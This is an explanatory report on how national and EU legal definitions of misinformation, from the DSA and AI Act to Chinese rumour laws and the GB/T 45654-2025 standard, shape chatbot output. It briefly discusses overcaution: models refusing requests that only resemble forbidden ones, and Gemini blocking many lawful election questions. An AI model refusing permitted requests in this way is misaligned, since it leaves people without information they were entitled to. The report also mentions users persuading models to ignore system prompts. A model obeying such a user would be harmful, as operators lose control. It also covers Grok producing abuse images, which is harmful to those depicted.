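# How Different Countries' Legal Definitions of Misinformation Shape What Language Models Will Say

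## What a legal definition of false information contains, and where it can enter a model

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Disinformation is the narrower category of such information spread to deceive or for gain. Governments have been passing laws against online falsehood since the mid-1990s, and more than half the world's countries now have at least one. Most of the drafters had newspapers, social media users and platforms in mind, but their laws now also affect language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models compose answers instead of passing on what someone else has posted.

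One model often serves people in dozens of countries, and those countries disagree about which falsehoods, if any, the law should regulate. How much this disagreement affects a given answer depends on how each law defines false information and on where a developer can apply that definition when building or running the model.

### Misinformation, disinformation and malinformation

The usual terms for false or harmful information come from a 2017 report that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan wrote for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. They divided what they called information disorder into three categories, based on falseness and harm. Misinformation is false information that people share without meaning harm, and disinformation is false information that people knowingly share to cause harm. Malinformation is genuine information that someone shares to cause harm, often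 by making private material public. A chatbot that gives out a private person's correct home address could be supplying malinformation.

Wardle and Derakhshan's "misinformation" excludes deliberate lies, though in ordinary speech the word covers them too. Official definitions differ further. In *The perils of legally defining disinformation*, Ó Fathaigh, Helberger and Appelman (2021) compare Wardle and Derakhshan's 2017 definition of disinformation with two that underlie European Union policy. The 2017 definition requires an intent to harm. The European Commission's 2018 definition requires only an intent to deceive the public or to gain economically, so read literally it would cover any misleading advertisement. The other, from an expert group advising the Commission, includes "inaccurate" information as well as false and misleading information. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues concluded that all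 three were too broad to serve as legal categories and should only be used to mark out an area of policy.

### The parts of a legal definition

A statute on false information has six parts: what counts as false, whether the speaker must know of or intend the falsehood, what harm the law requires, which subjects it covers, who decides, and what the consequences are.

Laws differ on whether information must be false to be prohibited. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods concerns false statements of fact. Eritrea's 1996 press law, an early case in *Lawful but Awful* (Chesterman, 2025), forbade journalists to spread information "the veracity of which has not been ascertained", which includes true reports that nobody has checked yet. Egypt's penal code extends to "tendentious" news. Officials can also misjudge what counts as false information. A public education campaign in Singapore listed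 satire as a kind of fake news, and the council behind it had to issue a correction.

Lithuania's statute requires intent, defining disinformation as "intentionally disseminated false information", but other laws do not. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a survey of 409 laws, bills and policy documents (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026), counts 185 that cover people who knowingly share false information and 69 that cover people who share it carelessly or by accident, up from 14 in 2018. The survey also separates knowledge from motive, since a person may know that a story is false and share it without wanting to deceive anyone.

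Suppose a resident posts to a neighbourhood group that the tap water is contaminated. The water is fine, but the resident heard the claim from a friend and believes it. Under a statute that punishes anyone who knowingly spreads false information about public health, the resident has committed no offence. If the statute omitted the word "knowingly", the same post would be a crime.

Harm may mean damage to one person or a threat to the public. None of the three definitions that Ó Fathaigh and colleagues compared requires proof of actual damage. The subjects a definition lists also determine how broad the law is. Russia's 1996 criminal code singled out knowingly false statements about terrorism, crimes and elections. Across their whole survey, Abbas and colleagues found that 167 instruments covered national security or terrorism, 116 the protection of minors, 89 public health and 78 elections,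 with many covering several of these subjects.

About a quarter of the 409 instruments authorize a body to decide whether a statement is true. A preliminary reading by Abbas and colleagues suggests that a minister or an agency usually makes the first decision and courts hear appeals. In Singapore, a minister may act on a false statement of fact if the minister believes that doing so is in the public interest.

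The most common consequences are punishments. Fines appear in 70% of the instruments and prison in 59%, compared with 41% for removal and 26% for corrections. These are not shares of law in force, because the instruments include bills and non-binding codes. Newer laws often require platforms to assess and reduce risks, which does not require a ruling on any single statement. A country may also attach no consequence to false information because its constitution protects most false speech.

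### The human rights test

Legal definitions of false information can be judged against Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information. Its third paragraph sets the conditions under which a state may limit that freedom. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) is the standard interpretation of those conditions.

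First, the restriction must be "provided by law". The public must have access to the rule, the wording must be precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and officials may not have unfettered discretion in applying it. Second, the restriction must serve one of the listed aims: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Third, it must be necessary and proportionate. The state must choose the least intrusive measure that would work and show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

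To satisfy Article 19, a government must show which protected interest a statement threatens. Proving the statement false is not enough, because accuracy is not one of the listed aims. The Committee adds that the Covenant permits no general ban on erroneous opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. On defamation, it advises states to avoid penalising untrue statements about public figures published "in error but without malice". The tap-water law without "knowingly" would easily meet the second condition, since public health is a listed aim. It would probably fail the third, because a notice from the water company would be enough to protect public health.

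Many real laws do badly on the first condition. Khan (2021), the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, addressed the subject in *Disinformation and freedom of opinion and expression*, a report to the Human Rights Council. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Criticizes Measures by Countries to Check Disinformation*, Khan objected to internet shutdowns and to "vague and overly broad laws" that criminalise or chill online speech, because such measures are incompatible with human rights law and likely to deepen public mistrust.

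The Covenant binds states, not the companies that train models. But a person who asks a chatbot a question is seeking and receiving information, so a government order about what the chatbot may answer is subject to the test. Some scholars apply the same standard to the companies' own rules. Abbas and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama, which found that the content policies of leading AI developers often fell short on legality, legitimacy and necessity.

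### Where such laws began and how they spread

Chesterman's dataset is the fullest early count of these statutes. Chesterman and three research assistants searched for terms such as "fake news" and "disinformation" across all 193 UN member states and found 151 national laws adopted between 1995 and the end of 2023. There were 45 such laws in 2016. Between 2016 and 2023, the number of countries with at least one rose from 37 to 102.

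Three countries passed laws in 1996 for quite different purposes. The United States relieved platforms of most responsibility for what their users post. Eritrea extended its press rules to new media. Russia dropped the Soviet-era crime of spreading fabrications that defame the state and wrote its narrower offences. The American law counts towards the 151 even though it mainly limits liability, so the total is a better measure of legislative attention than of restriction.

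Much of the early growth in these laws came from Africa and Asia. Early adopters tended to have lower freedom ratings from the American organisation Freedom House and to be somewhat poorer, though the link with income is weak. Internet use does not seem to have driven adoption; if anything, early adopters had fewer people online. Western states started later but then adopted laws quickly. In the UN's "Western Europe and Others" group, only the United States and Australia had a relevant law in 2016, and by 2023 fourteen countries did.

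National security is the purpose these laws state most often. Laws on public health rose from 11 to 33 in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, and governments later repealed at least eight of them. Chesterman also scored each country's laws out of 20 for breadth and severity. Liability for people who share falsehoods innocently adds five points, more than any other item, including the power to imprison. China, Kyrgyzstan, Singapore, Syria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates scored the maximum.

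The 2026 survey found 271 binding instruments at the end of 2025, about a third more than the 205 that met the same criteria in 2023. The earlier count of 151 is not comparable because it used narrower criteria. Of the instruments adopted before 2016, 38% target platforms, compared with 69% of those adopted from 2023 to 2025, while the share aimed at individual creators fell from 89% to 65%. Less free countries still grant somewhat stronger powers, but the correlation is modest (r = −0.35 across 132 jurisdictions).

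Both counts cover laws as written, not their enforcement, and both leave out general law on matters such as defamation. Leaving out general law is a large omission because, as Meese and Tan (2026) show in *Addressing Misinformation and Disinformation*, older rules on defamation, fraud, consumer protection, privacy and elections already provide much of the legal protection against false statements. They also find little consistency in scope among the newer laws.

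### How a model is built, and where a rule can act

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage of training, computers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to improve its predictions of the next fragment. Nobody enters facts individually, so what the finished model produces about a vaccine or a disputed border depends on which statements were common in the text and the settings in which they appeared.

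The training data is therefore the earliest point where a rule can affect a model. A developer can leave out whole websites or use software to remove certain kinds of passage, and China sets numerical thresholds for this step. This filtering affects every later copy of the model. It is also imprecise, because removing every page that contains a rumour also removes the pages that debunk it.

After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions until it goes through post-training. People write example answers, human raters or another model score the model's attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the weights towards the answers that score well. To guide the scoring, developers usually write a behaviour policy, which describes what the model should and should not say. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude is one of the company documents that Abbas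 and colleagues mention. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse, meaning to decline or avoid a task. The model then also refuses requests that merely resemble the ones in the training examples, and such a refusal is wrongful if the applicable rule would have allowed the request.

Once the model is in service, its weights stay fixed, but the developer can still steer it with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software places before the user's message. The instructions may be to follow a certain style, avoid a subject, or refer questions about voting to an election authority. An operator can change the prompt in minutes and use different versions for different countries. It is the weakest of these controls, because the model may follow it imperfectly and a determined user can sometimes persuade the model to ignore it.

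A filter is separate from the language model. It is either a list of keywords or a second, usually smaller model that classifies text, and it checks the user's message, the language model's answer, or both. When it finds a match, the service can block the exchange or send a stock reply instead. OpenAI offers developers a classifier for potentially harmful inputs and outputs.

Some developers publish their models' weights for download. The weights reflect whatever the developer did to the training data or in post-training, but the system prompt and the filter stay on the developer's own service. A downloaded model and the official app can therefore answer the same question differently, and a researcher who compares them can often work out at which stage a restriction was added.

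### Why these laws fit models poorly

Suppose now that the tap-water rumour comes from a chatbot answering a resident's question. Nobody could be charged under the statute that includes "knowingly". The developer knows that its model makes mistakes but did not know about this one. The resident asked in good faith. The people whose writing went into the training data had never heard of the town, and the model is not a legal person whose knowledge or intent a court could examine. Ó Fathaigh and colleagues noticed a version of this problem before chatbots were common. They point out that the leading definitions seem to assume a single actor behind each piece of disinformation, although several people may share in making and spreading it.

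The laws also assume publication. Chesterman points out that the law does not normally cover private falsehoods, such as a hateful lie in a diary or an unsent threat on a word processor. A chatbot's answer falls somewhere between private writing and publication. One person reads it, the next person to ask may get different wording, and there is no public post to which an authority could attach a correction. Labelling does not easily solve this problem, because synthetic text is much harder to mark consistently than images or video. Abbas and colleagues also find that chatbot output remains comparatively unregulated.

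Courts can act on a model's false statement when it injures someone in particular. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich held, in preliminary proceedings, that Google could be directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. The court treated the summary as Google's own content rather than a reproduction of other people's pages. Google has appealed. In the United States, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false claims by its chatbot, including that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of January 2021. Meese and Tan report that the case was settled. Both disputes had a claimant defending a reputation, but there is usually no such claimant when a model gives a wrong answer about tap water or a polling date.

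For most false answers, then, the law affects the model only through a developer's decision about how to comply, and some parts of a definition are easier to apply than others. A classifier can recognise subjects such as elections or epidemics, but it can detect very little about the speaker's state of mind. A filter built to stop the water rumour has only the text to go on, so it may also stop a resident who asks whether the rumour is true or a reporter who is drafting a rebuttal. The decision also moves from a minister or judge, who under the statute rules on one statement after somebody has made it, to a developer, who has to decide in advance for every answer the model will give.

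## The European Union: lawful but harmful disinformation as a risk to be managed

European Union regulators supervise how the largest online services make such advance decisions. The EU has no general ban on false information. Its main instrument, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), known as the Digital Services Act (DSA), requires very large services to study and reduce the harm they could do to elections, public debate or public health. ChatGPT has been one of those services since August 2026.

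### The Commission's definition of disinformation

In a 2018 policy paper, the European Commission, the EU's executive, defined disinformation as "verifiably false or misleading" claims that are intended to deceive the public or bring economic gain, and are capable of causing public harm.

The word "verifiably" excludes opinions and predictions, which nobody can check. "Misleading" covers true statements arranged to give a false impression, such as an accurate count of people who died after vaccination presented as a count of people the vaccine killed. Either intent to deceive or economic gain is enough, so a website owner who invents cancer cures for advertising revenue meets the definition even if he doesn't care whether anyone believes them. Public harm means a threat to democratic politics and policymaking, or to public goods such as health, security and the environment. The paper excludes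 reporting errors, satire, parody and clearly identified partisan commentary. A 2020 Commission plan loosened the wording by adding political gain to the motives and dropping "verifiably".

This definition excludes a chatbot's mistake about tap water because neither motive is present, but it covers a user who has the chatbot write two hundred fake eyewitness accounts of contamination, even if some sentences are the same as in the mistaken answer.

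Meeting the definition has no legal consequence by itself. The 2018 paper was a statement of policy, and the word "disinformation" appears in the DSA's preamble but not in its articles. The DSA defines illegal content as anything that breaks EU law, or the law of a member state where that law is compatible with EU law. A false claim, even a deliberately deceptive one, is therefore illegal only if another law forbids it, for instance as fraud, defamation or Holocaust denial.

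The DSA covers lawful falsehoods through Article 34, which deals with systemic risks. A very large service must assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", along with effects on public security, public health, minors and users' well-being. It must also assess the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, so a company that suppresses too much also creates a risk it has to assess. Nobody breaks the DSA when a chatbot gives one voter the wrong polling date, but if it often gives wrong dates before elections, its developer has a foreseeable effect on an electoral process to address.

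### From a risk assessment to a model's answers

The Commission can designate a platform or search engine as "very large" once it has 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The extra duties begin four months later, starting with the risk assessment. The company must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Under Article 34, the assessment covers the service's design, its "related systems" and the ways people use it. A chatbot company might test whether its model gives correct registration deadlines in every EU language, whether its search tool retrieves propaganda sites, and how easily a user can get it to produce fake local news in bulk.

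Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has found. The article gives examples, such as redesigning a feature, changing the terms of use, testing algorithms or marking deepfakes, but the company chooses its own measures. If its model gives wrong polling dates, the company could add a line to the system prompt that refers voters to the electoral authority, change the post-training, or install a filter that blocks election questions. Any of these might reduce the risk, but the filter would also stop the model from telling a first-time voter how to register.

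The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) contains the most specific official advice on elections. For generative AI, it recommends relying on official electoral information where possible, citing outside sources accurately, warning users about errors, and having testers try to make the system misbehave, but it does not include a list of false claims.

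Each year an independent auditor, paid by the company, checks whether the company has met these duties. The company must later publish its assessment and the audit report, though it may remove confidential parts. If the Commission suspects a breach, it can demand information, open formal proceedings and issue preliminary findings, to which the company may reply. The Commission can then accept binding commitments from the company or fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

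In the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated 3 December, officials criticised how Meta assessed and mitigated the risk of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Their preliminary view was that Meta had not examined known tactics closely enough, including adverts in which AI-generated likenesses of public figures appear to endorse an investment, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged across four annual reports. Officials suggested better procedures, including verifying advertisers, improving the tools for reporting scams and training reviewers, but did not specify sentences to delete. Fraud is illegal, however, so this is an easier case than a lawful falsehood about a vaccine would be.

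### The disinformation code

A company can support its claim that it has reduced a risk by following the Code of Conduct on Disinformation. The code began in 2018 as a voluntary agreement with technology companies, and a stronger version followed in 2022. Its 44 commitments cover areas such as advertising revenue for disinformation sites, fake accounts, political adverts, fact-checking and access to data for researchers. In February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, recognised it as a code of conduct under the DSA, with effect from 1 July.

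Signing is still voluntary, but the annual audit of a very large service now covers the commitments it has signed. If a company refuses to take part without a proper explanation, the Commission may consider that when deciding whether the company has broken the DSA. The Board also reports each year on the most prominent systemic risks. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* dates the first report to November 2025.

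Companies can leave the code, as X did in 2023, and signatories choose which commitments apply to their services. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into search results or YouTube. The code uses "disinformation" as an umbrella term that includes misinformation shared innocently, which makes its definition broader than the 2018 one. The code's commitment on AI concerns transparency and manipulative practices and includes no guidance on what a model should say about any particular subject.

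### Which chatbots the Commission supervises

ChatGPT is the first chatbot the Commission has designated, and it is classed as a very large online search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the decision came on 31 August 2026 and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Hajdari (2026) notes in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that OpenAI had reported about 159 million average monthly users of its search function in the EU.

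The classification fits awkwardly because the DSA was built for services that spread other people's content, as the media law researcher Mast (2026) pointed out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*. Mast still found the decision defensible because the DSA allows a search engine to present results in any format. Mast also expected other chatbots with search functions to follow once they have enough users. As of February 2026, no court had interpreted the DSA's definition of a search engine for generative AI, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

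Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the decision covers. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) cited Politico's reporting to argue that it excludes most conversation. Asking for the names of candidates in a local election would fall under the DSA, but discussing whom to vote for might not. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) thought that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would then have to assess. The Commission had not published the decision itself when Mast commented in early September.

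The practical effect also depends on how OpenAI responds. If it retrains a model that handles both search and conversation, the changes will probably affect both. A filter on search results alone would not affect conversation.

Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, which now include AI-generated answers, have been on the Commission's list since April 2023. In March 2024 the Commission asked both companies how they were managing the risks of generative AI. In May it sent Microsoft a binding demand, citing false answers and deepfakes that could mislead voters. The Commission's register of supervised services, updated on 24 July 2026, shows no formal proceedings against either search engine. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were not listed there as separate services, and the August decision did not add them.

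The most advanced case about a chatbot concerns Grok, which the company behind X developed and built into the platform. The Commission has designated X, not Grok. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced proceedings on 26 January. The Commission is investigating whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, particularly manipulated sexual images, and whether X sent it a risk report before adding the chatbot. The case is not mainly about false claims, although the Commission had earlier questioned X about antisemitic output from Grok, according to IT-Online's copy of the announcement.

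The question was still undecided on 3 December, when the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) reported in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it. The Commission's answer will also matter to OpenAI, because the status of ChatGPT's conversations depends on the same phrase.

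### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies to AI systems and models regardless of how many users they have. The labelling duties in its Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. People must be told that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect, although those with systems already on the market had until 2 December. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The same goes for AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

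Under Article 50, whether a text needs a label depends on how someone produced it, not on whether it is true. An accurate report about a flood may need a label if a model wrote it and nobody checked it, but a report of an invented flood needs none if a reporter wrote it without AI.

Another provision, Article 5, prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The code of practice for general-purpose AI models also covers manipulation. The Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, requires their developers to assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

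The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. A model could meet this definition without saying anything false, for example by wearing down a minister's resistance with carefully chosen facts, and a simple error such as a wrong treaty date would not meet it. The developer tests the model's capabilities, estimates the risk, decides whether it is acceptable, adds safeguards if needed and reports to the Commission's AI Office.

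Neither the DSA nor the AI Act lists forbidden claims. Mast suggested that the two could complement each other if the AI Act dealt with risks in the model and the DSA dealt with the service as people use it, though the boundary between them is still unclear.

### National laws against false news and Holocaust denial

Some member states do forbid false statements, which can make those statements illegal content under the DSA. Their definitions differ in nearly every part.

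| Law | What it covers | State of mind | Harm | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, press law of 1881, Article 27 | False news and fabricated or falsified documents | Bad faith | Has disturbed the public peace, or could | Fine of up to €45,000 |
| France, election law of 2018 | Inaccurate or misleading factual claims, spread on a massive scale by artificial or automated means | Deliberate spreading | Could distort the coming vote | Court order to stop the spread |
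| Lithuania, law on public information | "Intentionally disseminated false information" | Intent | None in the definition | Ban on dissemination |
| Malta, criminal code, Article 82 | "False news" | Malice | Likely to alarm the public or disturb public order | One to three months in prison |
| Germany, criminal code, section 130 | Public approval, denial or downplaying of Nazi genocide | Intent | Capable of disturbing the public peace | Up to five years in prison, or a fine |

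France's 2018 law applies only in the three months before a national or European election, and gives the judge 48 hours to rule. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, narrowed the law further by requiring that a claim be obviously false and obviously likely to affect the vote, and by excluding opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and exaggerations.

In the first case, in May 2019, two politicians asked a court to order the removal of a tweet in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, wrote that protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. The court refused because the tweet exaggerated a real event and nobody had shown that bots or paid promotion were spreading it. A chatbot that gave thousands of voters the same wrong polling date would be closer to the automated, massive spread the law describes, but the spread would not be deliberate.

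Bans on Holocaust denial come closest to prohibiting a specific claim. France added its ban to the press law in 1990, making it a crime to contest the crimes against humanity judged at Nuremberg. Prosecutors do not have to prove any threat to the public peace. Lithuania also bans denial of Soviet crimes if it is threatening, abusive or insulting, or disturbs public order. A 2008 EU decision requires all member states to punish public denial or gross trivialisation of genocide, at least where it is likely to incite violence or hatred. These bans are in tension with the UN Human Rights Committee's view that the Covenant does not permit general bans on wrong interpretations of the past, but the European Court of Human Rights has repeatedly upheld convictions for Holocaust denial.

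Most of these offences require a public statement. An answer in a private chat may not count as public, but Grok also replies publicly to people's posts on X, and French prosecutors have been looking into its replies there about the Holocaust.

### Do vague duties suppress lawful speech?

Critics of the DSA say that it leads companies to suppress lawful speech even when no official orders it. There is no settled definition of a negative effect on civic discourse. A company that does too little about such effects may face a large fine, but it loses little by removing some lawful speech, so removing more is the safer choice. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee made a similar argument in a 2025 report that called the DSA a foreign censorship threat.

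The argument is probably stronger for chatbots than for social media. When a platform deletes a post in the EU, the user is entitled to a statement of reasons and can appeal. Someone who gets an evasive answer from a chatbot probably has neither right and may not notice that anything is missing.

The Commission replies that the DSA is neutral about content and does not require anyone to remove lawful speech. The text supports this up to a point, since companies must consider fundamental rights when choosing their measures. The legal scholar Martin Husovec argued in 2024 that the Commission may press for neutral measures, such as design changes, but may not use its risk powers to have particular lawful views suppressed, which only a legislature could require. This limits what officials can demand, but a nervous company could still suppress lawful views on its own.

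Enforcement so far gives the critics little support. By the end of August 2026, fines under the DSA totalled about €870 million, according to Hajdari. AliExpress and Temu paid most of that over the sale of illegal goods. X was fined the remaining €120 million for its misleading blue checkmarks and failures over advertising records and researchers' access to data. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government. A Commission spokesperson answered that officials were enforcing the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case", which addresses the charge of bias but not the worry about lawful speech.

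The Commission's closest case to political disinformation, opened against TikTok in December 2024 after Romania's annulled presidential election, has not produced a fine. In the more recent *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission objected to how the feed draws users into "rabbit holes", not to false claims in the videos.

Fines are poor evidence about caution, though, because a company that over-complies is never fined. Google blocked Gemini from answering many election questions before the 2024 European Parliament election, which is consistent with the critics' prediction. It did the same in the United States, where no comparable duty applied, so fear of embarrassment may have been a sufficient motive.

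Risk reports might show more if they are done well. *From First to Second Iteration*, a civil society review by Liberties and EPD of how companies assess risks to civic discourse, includes among its benchmarks whether a mitigation's effect can be measured. The reports Vergnolle examined suggest that a company may also do too little. X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low risk, and its users then generated at least 23,000 such images with Grok. OpenAI's duty to assess ChatGPT begins only in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how designation changes a chatbot's answers.

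## China: banned content and the tests a model must pass

China regulates chatbots more directly than the European Union does. Its rules list content that a model may not produce, and a national standard in force since 1 November 2025 sets numerical pass marks for training data, answers and refusals. The list includes false information, but most of the other items, such as separatism and harm to the national image, can apply to true statements as easily as to false ones.

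### The 2023 measures on generative AI

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the main rules, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Research that never reaches the public is exempt.

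Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, harmony and patriotism. It then lists types of content that other laws already prohibit, including obscenity and content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. The last item is "fake and harmful information", which the measures do not define. On a natural reading, a statement must be both fake and harmful to break this rule, so a chatbot that gives the wrong year for the fall of the Qing dynasty has not broken it.

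The fifth paragraph of the same article deals with accuracy separately. It requires providers to take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to make generated content more accurate and reliable. Article 7 sets a similar duty for the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data. A provider can meet these duties by making a reasonable effort, but the ban on prohibited content is unconditional.

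Article 9 holds the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so when a chatbot produces something illegal, the authorities don't need to establish who knew about it. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers such content to stop generating it, remove it, report the matter and correct the model through further training, a remedy that few other laws name.

### False information in criminal and police law

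Article 4 refers back to older laws, which describe false information more narrowly. The central provision is Article 291-1 of the Criminal Law, numbered 291a in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020). It covers anyone who invents an "emergency, epidemic, disaster, or situation that needs police involvement" and spreads it online or in other media, or who deliberately passes on such a story knowing it is fake. In both cases, the story must seriously disrupt public order. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven if the consequences are serious.

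The legislature added this offence in 2015. Human Rights Watch (2015) objected that it could apply to people who merely share information that differs from the official version of events. The law requires that a person fabricated the information or knew it was false, but a court that accepts the official version as true may find it easy to infer either.

Less serious cases go to the police under the Public Security Administration Punishments Law. Legislators revised the law in June 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *China revises public security administrative penalty law* (2025) describes the revision as the law's first major overhaul in nearly two decades. Article 29 of the official Chinese text, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国治安管理处罚法* (2025), punishes "intentionally spreading rumours" and falsely reporting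 dangers, epidemics, disasters or police incidents. The penalty is five to ten days' detention, with an optional fine of up to 1,000 yuan (about $140). Minor cases carry a shorter detention or a fine.

The old version had no "intentionally" before "spreading rumours", did not mention disasters, and capped the fine at 500 yuan. The added word would protect the resident who believed the tap-water rumour only if it means that a person must know the story is false, not just that they meant to post it. Chesterman's maximum score for China predates the change.

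The 2016 Cybersecurity Law also forbids people to use networks to invent or spread false information that disrupts the economic or social order. Amendments to that law took effect on the same day as the new police law. They mostly concern other matters, such as state support for AI and for the security of AI systems, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (CSET, 2025). Zhang's Law Library of Congress notice, *China* (2026), adds that overseas parties are now liable for any activity that endangers the country's cybersecurity. The earlier wording dealt with critical infrastructure. Article 20 of the 2023 measures is the more immediate threat to a foreign chatbot, because it lets the CAC have other authorities take "technical measures" against a service from abroad that breaks Chinese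 rules.

Other legal penalties also affect what a developer will allow a model to say. Article 299a of the Criminal Law punishes insulting or slandering "a hero or martyr", and Article 35 of the new police law covers people who disrupt public order by denying the deeds and spirit of heroes and martyrs. A historian's well-founded doubt about a wartime legend could count as denial. Under Article 286a of the Criminal Law, a network provider that neglects its legal duties on information security and then refuses an order to correct the problem commits a crime if illegal information spreads widely as a result. Its managers can go to prison for up to three years.

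### Who decides what is a rumour

The Chinese term for rumour, *yaoyan*, usually implies that the story is false, whereas in English a rumour is unconfirmed and may turn out to be true. The police law leaves *yaoyan* undefined, and some Chinese legal scholars want tighter limits. *网络谣言刑事治理的理念、路径与方案*, an article on how criminal law should treat online rumours, argues that the term should cover only false statements of fact with a close link to real life. It also argues that people who pass on a rumour should be prosecuted only if they actually knew it was false, and that disorder confined to the internet should not be enough for prosecution. These proposals suggest that current practice is looser.

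County-level police impose the penalties, and a neighbourhood police station can issue warnings and fines of up to 1,000 yuan on its own. The person penalised can then request an official review or sue. The ministry that runs the police was also the main drafter of the revised law, according to NPC Observer's *Public Security Administration Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China*, a record of the law's passage through the legislature.

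Huanqiu's *男子编造地震伤亡虚假信息博流量,被警方依法处罚* (2025) describes a typical case. After a magnitude 4.4 earthquake in Yunnan province in October 2025, a man surnamed Pan posted on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, that it had killed four people and injured 24. Local police summoned him and fined him 300 yuan after he admitted making up the figures to attract views.

For claims about government policy, an official website, the China Internet Joint Rumour-Refuting Platform, checks with the department responsible for the subject and publishes the result. Xuancheng Public Security Bureau's *公开曝光！累计处置10859个* (2024), a police repost of a CAC notice, describes a case in which users claimed that foreign institutions managed nearly all of China's social insurance funds. The platform consulted the responsible department and declared the claim untrue. It may well have been untrue, but under this procedure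 the department that a claim criticises is also the authority on whether it is false. By late May 2024, online platforms acting under CAC guidance had taken action against 10,859 accounts that year.

The best-known failure of the system came at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In January 2020, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan who had warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness, for making untrue statements. They withdrew the reprimand in March, after Li had died of the disease. State media distinguished deliberate fakes from honest mistakes during this period, and *Action taken to curb false rumors* (Cao, 2020) allowed that some inaccurate posts might have been well-intentioned, but that distinction had not helped Li.

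Officials now watch for rumours made with AI. The platform's review for February 2025, in Huanqiu's *利用AI造谣扰乱视听 联动整治维护网络清朗* (2025), lists invented school fires and false images of houses collapsed by an earthquake in Xinjiang. In those cases a person had the intent that the statutes require. The reviews could also help developers, because they list particular claims that officials treat as false, while the statutes cover only broad subjects such as epidemics.

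### Thirty-one risks

The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, turns the list in Article 4 into tests that a company can run. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a full English translation. Some of the companies that have to pass the tests helped to write them. The drafting organisations included DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

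An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, harming the national image, separatism, "false and harmful information" |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, trade secrets |
| Violating the rights of others | 7 | Defamation, privacy, harm to health |
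| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy or unhelpfulness in medicine, finance or counselling |

Much of this would be familiar to a developer in Europe or the United States. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, commenting on the standard's 2024 predecessor, makes the same point about the guidelines on bias, privacy and copyright. It contrasts them with the guidelines on China's political system and history, which reflect the country's tight internet censorship.

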